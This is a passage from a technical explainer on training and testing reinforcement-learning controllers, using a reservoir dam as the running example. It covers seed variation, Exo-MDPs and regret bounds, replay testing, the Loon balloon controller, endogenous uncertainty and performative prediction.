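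Echevarrieta and colleagues tested PPO on seven control tasks, with 30 seeds each, and found that common ways of selecting a policy, such as taking the last one or the one with the best training score, could select one considerably worse than the best. It is therefore worth saving policies during training. They recommend choosing among them by separate validation runs, within a limit on computation. They evaluated every policy from the same 500 starting states, which differed from those used for selection.

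The policy with the highest average score need not be the one chosen. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simulated robots learned to turn a peg by dropping it above a hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and often failed on a real robot. The researchers therefore added random errors to the actions of policies from several seeds and chose the policy that still succeeded most often. The dam firm could add small errors to every gate movement and prefer a policy whose score hardly changes.

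If the firm has too many policies and traces to test every combination, it can use a smaller set of tests. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh et al., 2023) presents a method for choosing a few test cases that still identify good policies, with a bound on the error relative to running the full set.

Reviewers should check whether the reported seeds were used for training or for testing. *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning* (2025) trained with one fixed seed and tested with 100 others, for 10,000 test episodes in total. These tests show how one trained policy performs under varied conditions, but not what a second training run would produce.

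### When to retrain

If one run in eight fails, the firm should discard it. If half of the runs fail, the firm should change the hyperparameters or the algorithm, because training with more seeds would not fix the cause. Tanaka and Mahmood found that two methods of limiting the range of values inside the network considerably reduced PPO's variation. The same methods did not generally help SAC, so the firm has to test a remedy on its own algorithm.

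The firm also has to retrain after changing the reward, the simulator or the learning program, and it should again use several seeds. Reusing the old seed doesn't make the comparison fair, because a new reward soon leads to different actions and different data. The old test results don't apply to the new policy either. Even if the new policy scores the same, it may manage the water differently, so the firm has to run the full set of tests before replacing the old policy.

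Retraining a policy that has passed its tests, when nothing has changed, brings new risks for a small gain in score that may only be test noise. If a deployed controller starts to do worse, the firm should first find out whether the cause is the training seed or the surroundings.

### Does the seed matter after the policy is frozen?

A skeptic could argue that seed variation is irrelevant once the firm has frozen a single policy and tested it, because the other seven runs will never operate the dam. Similarly, an airline cares much more about whether its own engine passed inspection than about how many engines the factory scrapped.

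The argument is largely right about the conditions the tests cover. If the firm has run the chosen policy on thousands of representative inflow traces, the scores of the policies it discarded add almost nothing to what it knows about how the chosen one performs on such traces. At that stage, a firm that has the budget for either more training runs or more tests of the chosen policy should usually run the tests.

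But a test that looks thorough can miss differences between policies that matter in use. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained four versions of a robot-arm policy on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. Their errors in predicting actions on held-out recordings differed by only about 1%, but on the real arm the four versions started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. These policies learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, and predicting recorded actions is a weaker test than operating a simulated dam. A second type of policy in the same study varied no more between seeds on the real arm than chance would explain.

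The discarded runs can help the firm find gaps in its tests. The engineer can give all the successful policies the same unusual situations, such as a nearly empty reservoir with a flood arriving, and compare their releases. If seven policies with similar scores release anywhere from 10 to 60 units, the training and tests have done little to determine what the controller should do there. The engineer can then ask the dam's operators for the right release and add the situation to the chosen policy's tests. Agreement among the policies is weaker evidence, because all seven learned from the same reward and simulator and may have learned the same mistake.

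## Disturbances that do not depend on the controller's actions

The firm can't reduce its uncertainty about the river, but it can test new policies on old inflow records because its actions don't affect the inflow. For the same reason, a learning algorithm can skip most of the experimenting that makes reinforcement learning slow and sometimes dangerous. Both benefits depend on assumptions that can be hard to meet.

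### The Exo-MDP

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of the cycle of states, actions and rewards. In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. An *Exo-MDP* is an MDP whose state has two parts: *x*, which the actions affect, and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi), an outside input that evolves by itself. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, write one step as:

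x′ = f(x, a, ξ′), where ξ′ follows P(ξ′ | ξ)

The letter *a* stands for the action, and a prime marks the next value. The distribution *P* depends on the current input but not on *x* or *a*. The function *f* is deterministic, so the same *x*, action and next input always lead to the same next *x*. The reward function *r* is also deterministic. The designer knows *f* and *r*, so only *P* is unknown.

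At the dam, *x* is the water level, *a* is the release and *ξ′* is the day's inflow. The function *f* is the water balance given earlier, with the level capped at the reservoir's capacity of 80 units.

The inflow may depend on earlier inflow, since a wet day is more likely after another wet day. Liang and colleagues' main example is a shop, where *x* is the stock, *a* is the order and *ξ′* is the demand. The next stock is *x* + *a* − *ξ′*, or zero if demand exceeds *x* + *a*.

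### One trace scores every policy

Suppose the operators released 20 units a day while the river brought 30, 10 and then 50 units. The river would have brought the same water under any other policy. To find out how another policy would have done over those three days, the firm can therefore feed the recorded inflows into *f* with the releases that policy would have chosen. The calculation gives exact levels because nothing random remains.

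The penalties below use the earlier reward with *w* = 4 for each spilled unit and *c* = 1 for each surplus unit.

| Policy | Level after each day | Spilled | Surplus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 20 | 70, 60, 80 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Release 25 | 65, 50, 75 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Release 30 | 60, 40, 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Release 30 above level 60, otherwise 20 | 70, 50, 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The operators tried only the policy in the top row, yet their record scores all four. In symbols, if *V(π, trace)* is the total reward of policy *π* on one fixed trace, then the policy's expected reward is an average over the traces that the river might produce:

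V(π) = E[V(π, trace)]

The distribution of traces is the same for every *π*, so one recorded trace gives an unbiased estimate of every policy's value. These estimates are right on average, but each can still be inaccurate. For example, if the third day had brought 10 units instead of 50, releasing 20 a day would have cost nothing, and the policy in the bottom row would still have cost 10. The firm therefore needs many traces to choose between these two policies.

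A trace also shows how much a better policy could gain. A planner who knew the whole trace in advance would incur a penalty of 10 if the third day was wet and none if it was dry, an average of 5 if the two were equally likely. A real controller has to choose the third day's release before the water arrives, so its lowest possible average penalty is 10, which the policy in the bottom row achieves. The difference of 5 is the value of a perfect forecast, and training cannot recover it.

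The record has to contain the outside input itself, and fewer records do than one might expect. Suppose the dam has no inflow gauge, so the firm calculates each day's inflow as the change in level plus the release. On the third day that gives 80 − 60 + 20 = 40 units, which leaves out the 10 units that spilled because nobody measured them. Replaying 40 units with a release of 20 exactly fills the reservoir and spills nothing, so the replay omits the event the firm most needs to test. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes the same gap in shops' records, which show sales but not what customers wanted after the shelf was empty.

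### Learning without experiments

A reinforcement learning program ordinarily has to try actions that look poor, in case they turn out to be good. It doesn't need to do this in an Exo-MDP, because it only has to learn how the river behaves, and it learns that equally fast however much water it releases.

Liang and colleagues call this approach *pure exploitation*, because the program always takes the action that looks best on its current estimates. For problems with a limited number of states, they analyze a simple version. After each episode (one complete run of a fixed length), the program counts how often each outside input followed each possible previous input. It treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every state. It then follows that policy for the next episode.

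Working backwards matters because scoring every policy by replay would take too long. Even a toy dam problem with nine levels, three possible inflows, three possible releases and three days has 3⁸¹ policies, or about 4 × 10³⁸.

#### The regret bound

*Regret* is the reward lost over the learning period compared with using the best policy from the start. If *V\** is the expected reward of the best policy and *πₖ* is the policy used in episode *k*, the regret after *K* episodes is the sum of V\* − V(πₖ). Liang and colleagues prove that, with high probability:

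regret ≤ Õ(H²|Ξ|√K)

*H* is the number of steps in an episode, |Ξ| is the number of values the outside input can take, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound on total regret grows as √K, so the bound on average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K and halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Neither bound depends on the number of water levels or possible releases.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the program has no data from running the best policy. Liang and colleagues address this by considering a hypothetical run in which the best policy receives the same recorded inputs, so the proof also uses replay.

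When water levels are continuous, the program estimates the value of the level after the release but before the inflow, such as 60 − 20 = 40, as a weighted sum of *d* chosen features. If the features are well chosen and meet conditions on how they carry over from one step to the next, the bound becomes Õ(|Ξ|H√(dK)). If no weighted sum fits the true values, the resulting error can add a fixed loss to every episode that more data won't remove.

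#### Where greed fails

Liang and colleagues also prove that if *f* or *r* is unknown, then for every purely greedy algorithm there is a problem on which regret grows in proportion to *K*, so the average regret does not shrink.

Suppose, for example, that the dam gets a new turbine whose reward the firm doesn't know. Releasing water through the old gate earns 0.5 a day. The program initially estimates that the turbine would earn 0.4, but it would actually earn 0.9. A greedy program never opens the turbine, so it never corrects the estimate and earns 0.4 less per day than it could. Inflow records contain no information about the turbine, so someone has to try it to learn its reward.

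A firm can therefore use these results to justify greedy learning where *f* is just bookkeeping, as with stock in a shop, and perhaps for a well-surveyed reservoir, but not for a plant whose behavior it knows only roughly.

#### Sharper bounds

Maran and colleagues study nearly the same model, but *x* can change randomly as long as the designer knows the probabilities. They adapt two standard algorithms, UCBVI and Q-learning, to use the split. UCBVI estimates the probability of each transition and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Q-learning estimates each action's long-term reward directly. The adapted versions, ExAVI and ExAQ, need no bonus.

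In the table, *M* is the number of outside states (the same as |Ξ|), *N* is the number of values of *x*, and *A* is the number of actions. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Uses the split? | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | No | H²√(MNAK) + H³(MN)²A |
| ExAVI | Yes | H²√(MK) + H³M² |
| Q-learning | No | √(H⁵MNAK) |
| ExAQ | Yes | √(H⁵MK) |

For a dam with 81 levels and 10 possible releases, the split makes the leading term about 28 (√810) times smaller. ExAVI's leading term also grows with √*M*, whereas Liang and colleagues' bound grows with *M*.

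Maran and colleagues then show that, for any algorithm, there is a problem of this kind on which the expected regret is at least of order √(MK). This lower bound matches their upper bounds in the number of outside states *M* and the number of episodes *K*, but the upper bounds have extra factors of the episode length *H*.

*Exploiting Exogenous Structure* closes that gap for inputs that are independent from one step to the next. It replaces *M* with an *effective dimension*, *r*, the number of independent ways the input's distribution can affect the next state and the expected reward. *r* is never larger than *M*. If the program can observe the input, the best achievable regret is of order H√(rK). If it can't, as in the shop that sells out, the best achievable regret is of order Hr√K, which makes the bound three times as large when *r* = 9. In the paper's experiments on stock control and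 airline ticket sales, programs that could observe the input also had lower regret.

#### What the bounds are worth in practice

The bounds show which quantities make learning harder, but they are poor guides to how much data a firm needs. Liang and colleagues' first experiment has *H* = 5, five outside states and 250 episodes. Without its hidden factors, their bound on regret is about 1,980. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the regret could not have exceeded 5 × 250 = 1,250. For a dam with 365 daily steps in an episode and ten classes of inflow, the same bound would take about 13 million years to fall below the maximum possible regret.

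In practice, learning is much faster than this worst case. In that first experiment, which used randomly generated problems, the greedy program had lower regret than a version with an exploration bonus. It also did better in a second experiment, where the task was to buy and sell a stored good as its price changed.

Maran and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated taxi that carries passengers around a 5 × 5 grid, where traffic randomly blocks three points. ExAVI found the best policy within the first few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands. In a second test, a program had to sell up to 100 units of a security over a day, with the price limited to 1,000 possible values. ExAQ learned within 10 to 100 episodes. Standard Q-learning improved slowly, and PPO reached a similar return but was unstable.

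ExAQ learns faster than Q-learning because it uses each observed price change to update its estimates for all 101 × 101 combinations of stock held and stock to keep, while Q-learning updates only one. This form of replay takes more computing per step. The comparison also favors the new algorithms somewhat, because they started with full knowledge of how the taxi moves and how the stock adds up, which the standard algorithms had to learn. A firm that already has a good simulator would have that knowledge too, so the advantage is real, but only part of it comes from separating out the traffic or the price.

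#### Anything can be an Exo-MDP on paper

*Exploiting Exogenous Structure* proves that any MDP with finitely many states, actions and rewards can be written as an Exo-MDP. The construction draws an outcome for every pair of state and action in advance and treats the whole list of outcomes as the outside input. For a dam with nine levels and three releases, the list of next levels alone has 9²⁷ possible versions, about 6 × 10²⁵.

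The trick is useful for proofs, but an engineer cannot replay the list of answers, because the record contains only the answer for each action taken. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that its problem "is an Exo-MDP", and should ask how many values the outside input takes and whether anybody can measure it.

### Taking the weather out of the score

Outside inputs also slow down ordinary learning algorithms by adding noise to the reward. If the program tries a larger release in a wet week and the total reward falls, it can't easily separate the effect of the release from the effect of the rain. Researchers have proposed two ways to reduce this noise without changing which policy is best.

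#### Splitting the reward

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward into a part that the actions can affect and a part that they can't:

R = R_out(ξ) + R_act(x, ξ, a)

Suppose the dam's reward includes the cost of repairing the access road after heavy rain. That cost depends only on the rain and is the same for every policy, so the program can leave it out and still find the best policy. The penalty for spilled water has to stay, because it depends on both the inflow and the reservoir level.

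Removing the outside part usually makes the totals less variable, but not always. Trimponias and Dietterich (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, give the condition, which also appears in the earlier paper. If *B_out* and *B_act* are the totals of the two parts over a run, removing the outside part reduces the variance only when:

Var(B_out) > −2 Cov(B_out, B_act)

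They measure difficulty by the number of runs that guarantees an estimate within *ε* of a policy's true value with probability at least 1 − *δ*. By a standard inequality, this number is Var/(δε²). Suppose *B_act* has a variance of 9, *B_out* has a variance of 16, and the two are uncorrelated. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 5%, the formula gives 500 runs for the full reward and 180 for the reduced reward.

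Now suppose that wet years raise the repair bill but also make it easier to meet demand, so that the covariance is −10. The two parts of the reward partly cancel, so the full reward has a variance of only 5 and needs 100 runs. Removing the repair bill would therefore make learning slower.

An engineer who doesn't know which variables are outside inputs can try to find them in the data. In Trimponias and Dietterich's procedure, the program collects experience, searches for variables that the controller's actions don't influence, fits a formula that predicts the reward from them, and subtracts the prediction from later rewards. The procedure substantially sped up PPO on artificial test problems, although the 2018 paper also reports cases with no large gain. But if the procedure wrongly classifies the water level as an outside input, it will subtract reward that resulted from the controller's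 actions.

#### Comparing like with like

Algorithms such as PPO learn by making an action more likely when it does better than a *baseline*, usually the average return from the same state. In simplified form, each update moves the policy's weights by an amount proportional to:

(G − b) ∇log π(a | s)

A policy-gradient method changes the controller's parameters in proportion to (*G* − *b*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*), where *G* is the return that followed the action, *b* is the baseline, and ∇log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) proposes a baseline that also depends on the whole sequence of later outside inputs. A program that controls a reservoir then compares a release in a wet week with other releases in the same week.

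Suppose the policy picks either 20 or 30 units a day with equal probability and keeps that amount for three days. The third day's inflow is equally likely to be 50 units (the wet trace) or 10 units (the dry trace). The average return is −25 overall, −35 on the wet trace and −15 on the dry one.

| Trace | Release | Return | Return minus ordinary baseline | Return minus input-dependent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
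| Wet | 20 | −40 | −15 | −5 |
| Wet | 30 | −30 | −5 | +5 |
| Dry | 20 | 0 | +25 | +15 |
| Dry | 30 | −30 | −5 | −15 |

On the wet trace, releasing 30 was the better choice, but the ordinary baseline makes it less likely because every return on that trace was below that baseline. The input-dependent baseline makes it more likely. Averaged over the two traces, both baselines give +5 for releasing 20 and −5 for releasing 30, so they move the policy in the same direction in the long run. The input-dependent baseline lowers the average squared value from 225 to 125, which makes the updates less noisy.

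The averages agree for a general reason. If *b* doesn't depend on the action, its average effect on the update is:

Σ π(a | s) b ∇log π(a | s) = b ∇Σ π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

The sum is over all actions, and their probabilities always add up to 1. Later inflows don't depend on the release, so the baseline *b* may use them. Later demand might depend on the release, so a baseline that used demand could bias the policy. The controller never receives the future inflows. Only the training program uses them, and it can estimate the baseline by running the policy several times on the same trace.

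### The risk of discarding outside variables

Liang and colleagues and *Exploiting Exogenous Structure* both argue that a policy can be worse if it ignores variables the controller can't affect, such as rain. Both object to filtering these variables out altogether, which some researchers have proposed because fewer inputs make a smaller learning problem.

For example, say the dam's level is 60 and the day's inflow will be 50 or 10 with equal probability. Releasing 20 incurs a penalty of 40 if the day is wet and none if it is dry, for an average of 20. Releasing 30 always incurs a penalty of 10, so a controller without a forecast should release 30. If an upstream rain gauge reliably predicts the inflow, the controller can release 30 on wet days and 20 on dry ones, which lowers the average penalty to 5. Removing the gauge therefore doubles the average penalty, even though the controller's actions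 don't affect the rain.

Both papers direct this objection partly at *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables*, which seems unfair to its main result. The split removes part of the reward from training, but the remaining reward still depends on *ξ*, and so does the best policy. Trimponias and Dietterich say that their method applies even when every exogenous variable matters to the policy. The objection is sound against a designer who takes the title too literally and stops giving the controller measurements of *ξ*.

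A designer can safely discard an outside variable only if it affects neither the reward nor *x* and doesn't help predict any variable that affects either. At the dam, the designer can probably discard the pollen count, but not yesterday's inflow, because it helps predict today's.

### Balloons steered by past winds

The best-known controller trained on a recorded disturbance flew balloons for Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from the stratosphere. A Loon balloon has no propeller and can control only its height, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows the right way. The balloon is too small to change the wind, so the wind does not depend on the controller's actions.

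The controller had to keep a balloon within 50 km of a fixed point. Outside that range, the reward halved with every 100 km that the balloon strayed, according to *how to drive a balloon*, a news summary. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that training used tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The winds came from a historical record that is too sparse to describe the air around a single balloon. Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, explains that the developers filled the gaps with random noise so that the controller was trained on a wider range of plausible winds.

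Loon falls outside the theorems above, which assume that the controller can observe the outside input, or at least that its hidden values are independent from step to step. A balloon measures the wind only where it is and where it has just been, and it relies on uncertain forecasts for other heights. The balloon's actions don't affect the wind, but they do affect which winds it measures. Moving to another height to measure the wind there can be worthwhile, but it drains the battery.

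In July 2019, Loon flew a balloon with the learned controller over Peru, near a second balloon with the older, hand-designed controller. The learned controller kept its balloon consistently closer to the target. Both balloons met roughly the same winds, which was as close as Loon could get in the real atmosphere to replaying the same winds for each controller.

A larger test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and covered nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons in the air at once. Loon chose a place where the older controller already performed very well. Candido reports that the learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power. *how to drive a balloon* reports 7 percent more time on target and 4 watts less power.

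The older controller headed straight for the center of the area and often overshot. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) shows the learned controller staying near the edge instead, where it could remain in range for longer. Loon moved the learned controller into normal service before the company closed in 2021.

This is strong evidence that a controller trained on past winds can work in new ones, at least over the equator. Osprey points out that the winds there change direction with height in a way that suits these balloons, but only for months at a time. Disturbances from higher latitudes probably also helped during the test. Elsewhere such variety is less reliable and often lies beyond the heights a balloon can reach, so the controller might do worse, because training on equatorial winds can't make up for the lack of a useful wind.

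#### Adding noise to a record

The dam firm could copy Loon and add noise to its inflow traces, turning fifty recorded years into thousands of training years, but it would have to choose the noise carefully. Suppose it adds an independent random amount to each day's inflow, with a standard deviation of 3 units. Over 30 days, the highs and lows mostly cancel, so the month's total has a standard deviation of only about 3√30, or 16 units. If the river instead runs 3 units a day above the record for a whole month, the total rises by 90 units, more than the reservoir holds. A program trained only on independent daily noise would hardly ever encounter such a month.

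Greaves and Castro's open simulator does not need a large archive because it generates winds with a neural network trained on historical data and then adds noise. A firm with few inflow records could do something similar. But the generator would learn from those same few records and might never produce a flood larger than any in them. The traces reserved for the final test should also be kept out of the generator's training data.

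### How to test by replay

Replay is cheap enough that a firm can test every candidate policy on every trace it has. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replay the operators' own past releases, and compare the calculated levels with the recorded ones. If they disagree, either *f* or the inflow record is wrong.
2. Include the wettest and driest years on record among the traces reserved for the final test.
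3. At each step, give the controller only what it would have known at that moment.
4. Run all the candidates on the same traces, and keep the results for each trace as well as the averages.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. A typical data file lists each date with the morning's level and the day's total inflow, but that total is known only in the evening. If the engineer gives the controller the whole row in the morning, the controller receives a perfect forecast of the day's inflow. In the earlier three-day example, a controller with this leak could achieve an average penalty of 5, while the best possible without it is 10. The engineer should suspect a leak whenever a policy does almost as well as a planner who knows the whole trace.

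Using the same traces for every candidate policy saves a lot of testing. Suppose the scores of two policies each have a standard deviation of 10 across traces, and their correlation is 0.9 because a wet year is hard for both. If the policies run on the same traces, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 − 180), or about 4.5. If each policy runs on its own set of traces, it is √200, or about 14, and the firm would need ten times as many traces for the same precision.

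Replay is much weaker evidence about rare events. If a policy never overflows the dam in 50 independent yearly traces, the true chance of an overflow could still be almost 6% a year, at 95% confidence. Running ten more policies on those traces doesn't help, because it adds no new years of data.

Disturbances that don't depend on the controller's actions can also change over time. The inflow record from the 1980s allows a fair comparison between policies, but the river may have become drier since then. The firm should report results for recent decades separately and add scenarios for a changed climate, which old records don't contain.

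### How to check that the input is action-independent

Replaying recorded inputs gives wrong results if the new policy would have changed those inputs. The engineer should first check whether operating the gates can affect the river upstream, either physically or through people's decisions. At an isolated mountain dam, it may have no such effect. On a river with several dams, the inflow depends partly on how much water the upstream operator releases, and that operator may take the level of the reservoir below into account.

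Data can then support or contradict this reasoning. Trimponias and Dietterich state the condition in terms of *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when a third is already known:

I(ξ′; x, a | ξ) = 0

For the dam, this means that, given today's outside conditions, the water level and the release provide no further information about tomorrow's inflow. The quantity is hard to estimate, so Trimponias and Dietterich instead use a type of correlation that is easier to calculate. The correlation is an exact test when the variables follow a joint normal distribution and an approximation otherwise.

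An operator's habits can make the test give the wrong result if it is done carelessly. Suppose operators usually release more when rain is forecast, and the firm has records of 100 mornings with a large release and 100 with a small one.

| Forecast | Wet days after a large release | Wet days after a small release |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Dry | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
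| All mornings | 58 of 100 (58%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

The upper rows show that the release makes no difference to rainfall once the forecast is known, even though large releases appear to bring rain in the bottom row. The engineer therefore has to include in *ξ* any information the operators used to choose the release.

The opposite error is also possible. If the operators released 20 units every day for ten years, they can't tell from the record whether the river responds to releases, because the releases never varied. Trimponias and Dietterich's guarantee requires data from a policy that sometimes takes every possible action in every state, which no dam owner will allow. They note that the guarantee stopped applying even to their own experiments as training went on, because PPO gradually stopped acting at random. A practical compromise is to vary the releases at random within a range the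 operators consider safe, though the conclusion then holds only within that range.

Even perfect data would show only that the input is statistically independent of the actions. To conclude that the actions have no causal effect on the input, the engineer must also assume that their effects do not cancel out. Suppose a large release led one upstream operator to hold back some water and another to let through the same amount extra. The test would show no dependence, but the effects could stop cancelling as soon as either operator changed policy.

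An input that fails the check may still have a part that doesn't depend on the controller's actions. If evaporation makes the dam's net inflow depend on the water level, the engineer can treat the tributary flows and the weather as the outside input and calculate evaporation inside *f* from the water level and the temperature. Maran and colleagues mention a similar fix in finance. A large sale can lower the price, but under mild assumptions an analyst can move this effect into the reward and keep a price process that the seller doesn't influence.

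The repair works only if the engineer knows how large the reaction is. The engineer can calculate evaporation from physics and a survey of the reservoir, but no such formula exists for the upstream operator's behavior. If that operator reacts to the level of the lower reservoir, the firm should record the releases from the upper dam as action-dependent and replay only the rain and the unregulated streams.

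## Surroundings that respond to the controller

Replaying old traces works badly for demand. Suppose the dam's operators released 20 units a day for years, users took all of it, and the firm wants to know what would happen if the controller released 30. Replaying the demand record leaves 10 units to spare every day. But if farmers respond by planting crops that need more water, and demand rises by half a unit for every extra unit released, only 5 units are left. The firm can't tell from the record which figure is right, because the release never changed.

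Other quantities are exogenous but action-dependent in the same way, such as the behavior of drivers around an automated car, prices in a market where the controller is a large buyer, and wear on the pumps of a factory downstream, which may fail sooner if the river level keeps swinging. The firm can't redesign any of these, but it also can't assume that the controller has no effect on them, as it can with the weather.

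### Three kinds of feedback

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* distinguishes three feedback loops around a learned controller. In *control feedback*, the policy reacts to what it observes. For example, a thermostat turns on the furnace when a room is cold. In *behavioral feedback*, results change the policy, so a smart thermostat might learn to turn on the furnace sooner. In *exo-feedback*, the wider domain shifts in response to the policy.

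*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of exo-feedback for the same thermostat. People in the house may dress differently once the indoor temperature follows a new pattern, and other appliances may use more electricity because of the heat. These changes can affect the temperature the thermostat measures, over a longer period than the other two feedback loops.

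| Feedback | Example at the dam | Typical time scale | Does freezing the policy stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The gates open as the level rises | Minutes to days | No |
| Behavioral | Training changes the policy after a spill | One training run | Yes |
| Exo-feedback | Farmers plant different crops | Seasons to years | No |

A frozen policy still affects farmers, so it may change the demand it was tested on. Retraining it on fresh data can then link the last two loops, because each new policy changes the demand that the next one is trained on. The same can happen with an ordinary predictive model if its owner keeps retraining it.

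Lambert and colleagues say that exo-feedback is by definition hard for a designer to predict. They propose documenting how the system and its surroundings evolve, which is one purpose of Reward Reports. But some responses are easier to foresee than others. For example, the firm can ask farmers what they would plant if they had 50% more water.

### Decisions that change probabilities and decisions that reveal facts

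Operations researchers call the two effects described earlier *type 1*, where a decision changes the probabilities of an uncertain quantity, and *type 2*, where it changes when the quantity's value becomes known. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (Herrala, Ekholm and Oliveira, 2023) gives maintaining a car engine as an example of type 1 and inspecting it as an example of type 2. Problems that combine the two are *type 3*.

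Type 2 has received more attention. Herrala and colleagues cite a 1998 paper on subcontracting by Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff as one of the earliest on Type 2. In a 2006 paper, Goel and Grossmann studied a chemical process whose yield the planner learns only after installing it.

Zhang and Feng (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, split type 2 further. In type 2a, a decision determines whether the uncertain quantity exists. In type 2b, it determines whether and when someone observes the quantity. Demand for a company's product can be all three types at once. The price changes the probabilities (type 1), demand exists only if the company launches the product (type 2a), and a contract can fix when customers place their orders (type 2b). At the dam, demand from a new canal exists only if somebody digs the canal (type 2a), and the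 firm learns how much farmers pump only if it installs meters (type 2b). If farmers pump less because they know about the meters, installing them also has a type 1 effect.

#### Why these problems are hard to solve

Planners usually draw the possible futures as a tree with a fixed probability on each branch. A type 1 decision changes those probabilities, so this tree doesn't work. A type 2 decision leaves the probabilities fixed but affects what the planner observes, and therefore which futures the planner can tell apart. The planner must make the same decision in any two futures that it can't yet tell apart, and the number of these constraints grows quickly. Herrala and colleagues describe a production planning example in which removing redundant constraints shrank the problem by about 99%, but it was still too large to solve optimally in a reasonable time.

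Pantuso and Hewitt make type 1 problems manageable by dividing the possible decisions into regions, each with its own probability distribution:

minimize c·x + Σ_d 1_d(x) E_d[Q(x, ξ)]

Here *x* is the decision, *c·x* is its immediate cost, and *Q* is the later cost once the uncertain quantity *ξ* is known. The term 1_d(x) equals 1 if the decision lies in region *d* and 0 otherwise, so it selects the distribution that goes with the decision.

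For example, say farmers plant wheat if the release is below 25 units a day and rice otherwise. Wheat needs 18 or 22 units with equal probability, and rice needs 26 or 34. Each released unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 3. The best release in the wheat region is 22, at a cost of 22, and the best in the rice region is 34, at a cost of 34. A planner who knows about the regions picks 22. A planner who has only seen rice years, and who takes that demand as fixed, picks 34 and sees rice demand again the next year. (Neither cost includes the value of the crops, which could reverse the answer.)

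Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues found that taking the response into account improved the objective by up to 3.2% in an illustrative example of their network of plants and products. The best network was sometimes more flexible and sometimes less flexible than the one chosen when the response was ignored, so a designer can't correct for the omission by always adding flexibility.

### When an experiment changes what it measures

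Exploration in reinforcement learning is a type 2b decision when it reveals a fixed fact, such as the reward of the new turbine in the earlier example. Zhang and Feng make this connection through *active learning*, which means using earlier results to choose each experiment. They stress that an observation changes the probabilities a decision maker assigns to an unknown but does not alter the underlying process.

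Experimenting on farmers is closer to type 3. A larger release reveals how they respond by causing them to respond. If they plant orchards, the firm can't restore the old demand by cutting the release next season. It should therefore start with ways of learning that have little effect on the farmers, such as surveys, meters and records from similar valleys.

*A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (Abtahi, Rahimian and Khademi, 2026) models a planner who chooses where to open facilities and how much costly effort to put into learning each customer's demand. In the classic version of the paper's assumption about learning, an effort of *n* cuts the variance of demand from σ² to σ²/n. In the paper's experiments, learning was most valuable when demand was initially very uncertain and learning was effective and cheap.

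Designers should apply the model with care, because its survey helps only by making demand itself less variable, which is a type 1 effect. The planner commits to the facilities and the survey at the same time, so the survey's results can't change where the facilities go, and the planner arranges deliveries only after learning the true demand. Information alone would therefore have no value. At the dam, a survey of farmers would improve the firm's forecast without making demand any steadier, so the firm should count a benefit only if it can still change its plan after reading the answers.

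### Retraining on data that the controller has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that influence what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on the new defaults, the model learns from data it helped to create.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point *z*. Two kinds of model are then of interest:

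- A *performatively stable* model θ_S has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself: θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ_S).
- A *performatively optimal* model θ_O has the lowest loss after each candidate has changed the data in its own way: θ_O = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. An optimal model may do better, but retraining can move the firm away from it.

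#### Five seasons at the dam

Assume that users adapt to each season's release as follows:

demand = 20 + 0.5 × (release − 20)

The firm retrains between seasons, and each new policy releases the latest demand plus a margin of 5 units. The table also shows what happens if the response is 1.2 instead of 0.5.

| Season | Release (response 0.5) | Demand | Release (response 1.2) | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
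| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 22.5 | 25 | 26 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 31 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 24.4 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 5 | 29.4 | 24.7 | 46.8 | 52.2 |

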